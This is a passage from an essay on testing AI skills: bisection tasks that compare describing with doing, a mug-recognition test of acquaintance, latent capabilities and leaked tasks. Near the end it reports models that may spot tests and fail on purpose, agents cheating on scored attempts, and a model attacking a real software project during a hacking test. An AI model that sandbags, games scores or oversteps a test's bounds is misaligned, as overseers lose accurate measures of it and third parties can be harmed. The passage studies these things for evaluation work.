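The same approach can show how much a correct description reveals about a skill. A tester writes a description item, a text-performance item and an environment task for the same skill. For example, the skill might be finding the version that broke a program, when version 1 worked and version 1,000 fails. The quickest way, which takes about ten tests, is to test the middle version, work out which half contains the fault, and keep halving.

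- For the description item, the model explains how to find the faulty version.
- For the text-performance item, the tester says that version 500 works and version 1,000 fails, and asks which one to test next. The answer is 750, or something close to it.
- For the environment task, the model gets the actual files and is allowed twelve tests to find the version.

The tester should ask the system to describe a method and to use it in separate conversations, since describing the method may help or hinder using it. Wang (2026) took a similar precaution in *MIRROR*, which tested whether 16 language models knew their own weaknesses. Each model was given the same questions in five formats, with a new conversation for each format. One format had the model bet points on its answers, and another let it skip questions. Because the questions were the same, differences between formats weren't due to some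 questions being harder.

Wang then gave the models longer tasks that included subjects they were weak in. On the parts covering those subjects, the models went ahead without help and got the answer wrong 60% of the time. Telling the models their scores made no significant difference. An external program that restricted what they could do alone reduced the figure to 14%. However, asking for help never counted as a failure, so a program that made a model ask for help every time would have reduced the figure to zero without making the model better at the work.

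The tester should also vary the conditions, because Ryle's marksman showed his skill by coping with a stronger wind. The tester could change the number of versions or what the program does, or use successive drafts of a recipe instead of a program. In a harder variant, the program sometimes fails by chance, so a skilled agent would repeat a test before trusting a surprising result.

An agent can have trouble finding a familiar procedure when the objects are new. Krishnan (2025), in *A Benchmark for Procedural Memory Retrieval in Language Agents*, tested search methods that help an agent find a useful record of an earlier task. For instance, an agent that has to clean a salt shaker could use a record of cleaning an apple. Several methods did much worse when the objects were new, although the new tasks also had fewer useful records to find. Performance dropped less with summaries that left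 out the objects. So an agent may fail the environment task because it can't find the right procedure, rather than because it can't carry it out.

With enough variants, the tester can report how often the model succeeds at the environment task when its description was correct, and how often when its description was incorrect. The figures in this table are invented:

| Invented model | Correct descriptions | Success when the description was correct | Success when it was incorrect | Success overall |
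|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 180 of 200 | 108 of 180 (60%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 59% |
| B | 100 of 200 | 80 of 100 (80%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 50% |

Model A would score far higher than model B on a test of descriptions (90% against 50%), but they succeed at the task almost equally often. Model B is four times as likely to succeed when it has described the method correctly, so its descriptions are useful evidence, while model A's provide little. However, model A's 50% success rate after incorrect descriptions is based on only 20 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 27% to 73%. As models get better at describing things, testers need more variants to collect enough incorrect descriptions.

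Even model B's figures don't show that a correct description *causes* success, because some variants may be harder both to describe and to carry out. To find out, the tester has to control which description the model has. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) does something similar with tasks that depend on earlier steps, measuring success when the model works out those steps itself and when the tester supplies correct or wrong answers to them. *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (2026) proposes comparable conditions for judgements of quality, with no cue, a correct cue or a misleading one.

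If a model fails the version-finding task by itself but succeeds when the tester explains the halving method, it either lacked the method or didn't think of it, like GPT-6 Astra with the biologists' hints. If the explanation doesn't help, the model is more likely to have trouble carrying out the method. The misleading description might tell the model to test the versions in order, which would use up its twelve tests long before it reached most faults. A model that ignores this advice and finds the version has a skill that doesn't depend on the tester's words.

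A model that has the skill may still follow bad advice, because developers train models to follow instructions. The tester could reduce this problem by presenting the advice as a colleague's suggestion that the model is free to ignore.

### Recognising one mug among many

Acquaintance requires a different test because it depends on past contact with a particular thing. A test of acquaintance should measure Kevin's memory for individual vases, even though that memory spoils a test of whether he can spot forgeries.

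A potter could make several mugs to the same design, with small irregularities in the glaze. The tester shows one of them to a system with a camera, takes it away, and later asks the system to pick it out from a row of five, in different light and from another side. The system mustn't keep a picture of the first mug, or it could pass by comparing two pictures. A system that guessed in ten such trials, with new mugs each time, would have less than a one in 10,000 chance of getting eight or more right.

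Nobody has written about these mugs, so the system can't have learned about them from the internet. It could still pass by writing itself a good description, such as "three dark specks below the handle". To check this, the tester could ask the system to write down everything it notices about the mug, then give only that text to a second copy of the system that has never seen the mug. If the second copy does just as well, the description was enough. If the first does much better, it has kept something from seeing the mug that it didn't put into words.

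This would be good evidence of perceptual contact with a particular mug, partly because the tester knows what she showed the system. It wouldn't distinguish that mug from a perfect duplicate, but a person's memory wouldn't either. Failure would be weaker evidence against such contact, since people also forget exact shades they have seen.

Passing the test isn't evidence of consciousness. A phone that unlocks for its owner's face also recognises a particular person it has been shown before, and few people think it is aware of her. A philosopher who thinks acquaintance requires conscious awareness would therefore want more than recognition, while someone who uses the word in its ordinary sense might be satisfied with it.

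### Hidden skills, leaked tasks and cost

A performance test can underestimate a model if the tester doesn't bring out what it can do. Before the main test, METR tries each new model on a small separate set of tasks, chooses tools that suit it and fixes irrelevant causes of failure. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes *latent* capabilities, which prompting or direct changes to a model's internal activity can bring out, from *absent* ones, which the model needs training to acquire. Even a hundred failed prompts don't prove that a capability is absent, because another prompt may still bring it out.

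A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, or even fail deliberately. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using AI to review GPT-5's written reasoning for signs of this. METR concluded that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose, but the review found many cases of cheating. The method works only if a model's written reasoning reflects what it is doing. More realistic tests are harder to recognise, but they can be dangerous, as when Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a test of its hacking ability.

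Cheating can matter even when the score depends on results. Chen and colleagues found it in 39 of their agents' 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent had resubmitted the same method to try for a better score by chance.

Leaked tasks can make a model look better than it is. Harding and Sharadin mention a set of questions about cause and effect that GPT-4 had largely memorised, so its right answers were poor evidence that it could reason about causes. METR keeps some tasks private and uses only services that don't store them. New variants protect better against leaks where they are easy to make, as with the mugs and the broken programs.

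The main reason to use description items is that testing without them takes more time and money. METR needs at least one or two weeks to evaluate a model, even after it has measured how long humans take on the tasks. Having three experts attempt each of its 31 longest tasks would take at least 744 hours of work, which would cost about $112,000 at the rate Chen and colleagues paid their researchers. The version-finding task would cost far less, since a program can create new faults and check the answers. No program can yet check whether a new evaluation of AI is useful, so METR's staff have to read each one.
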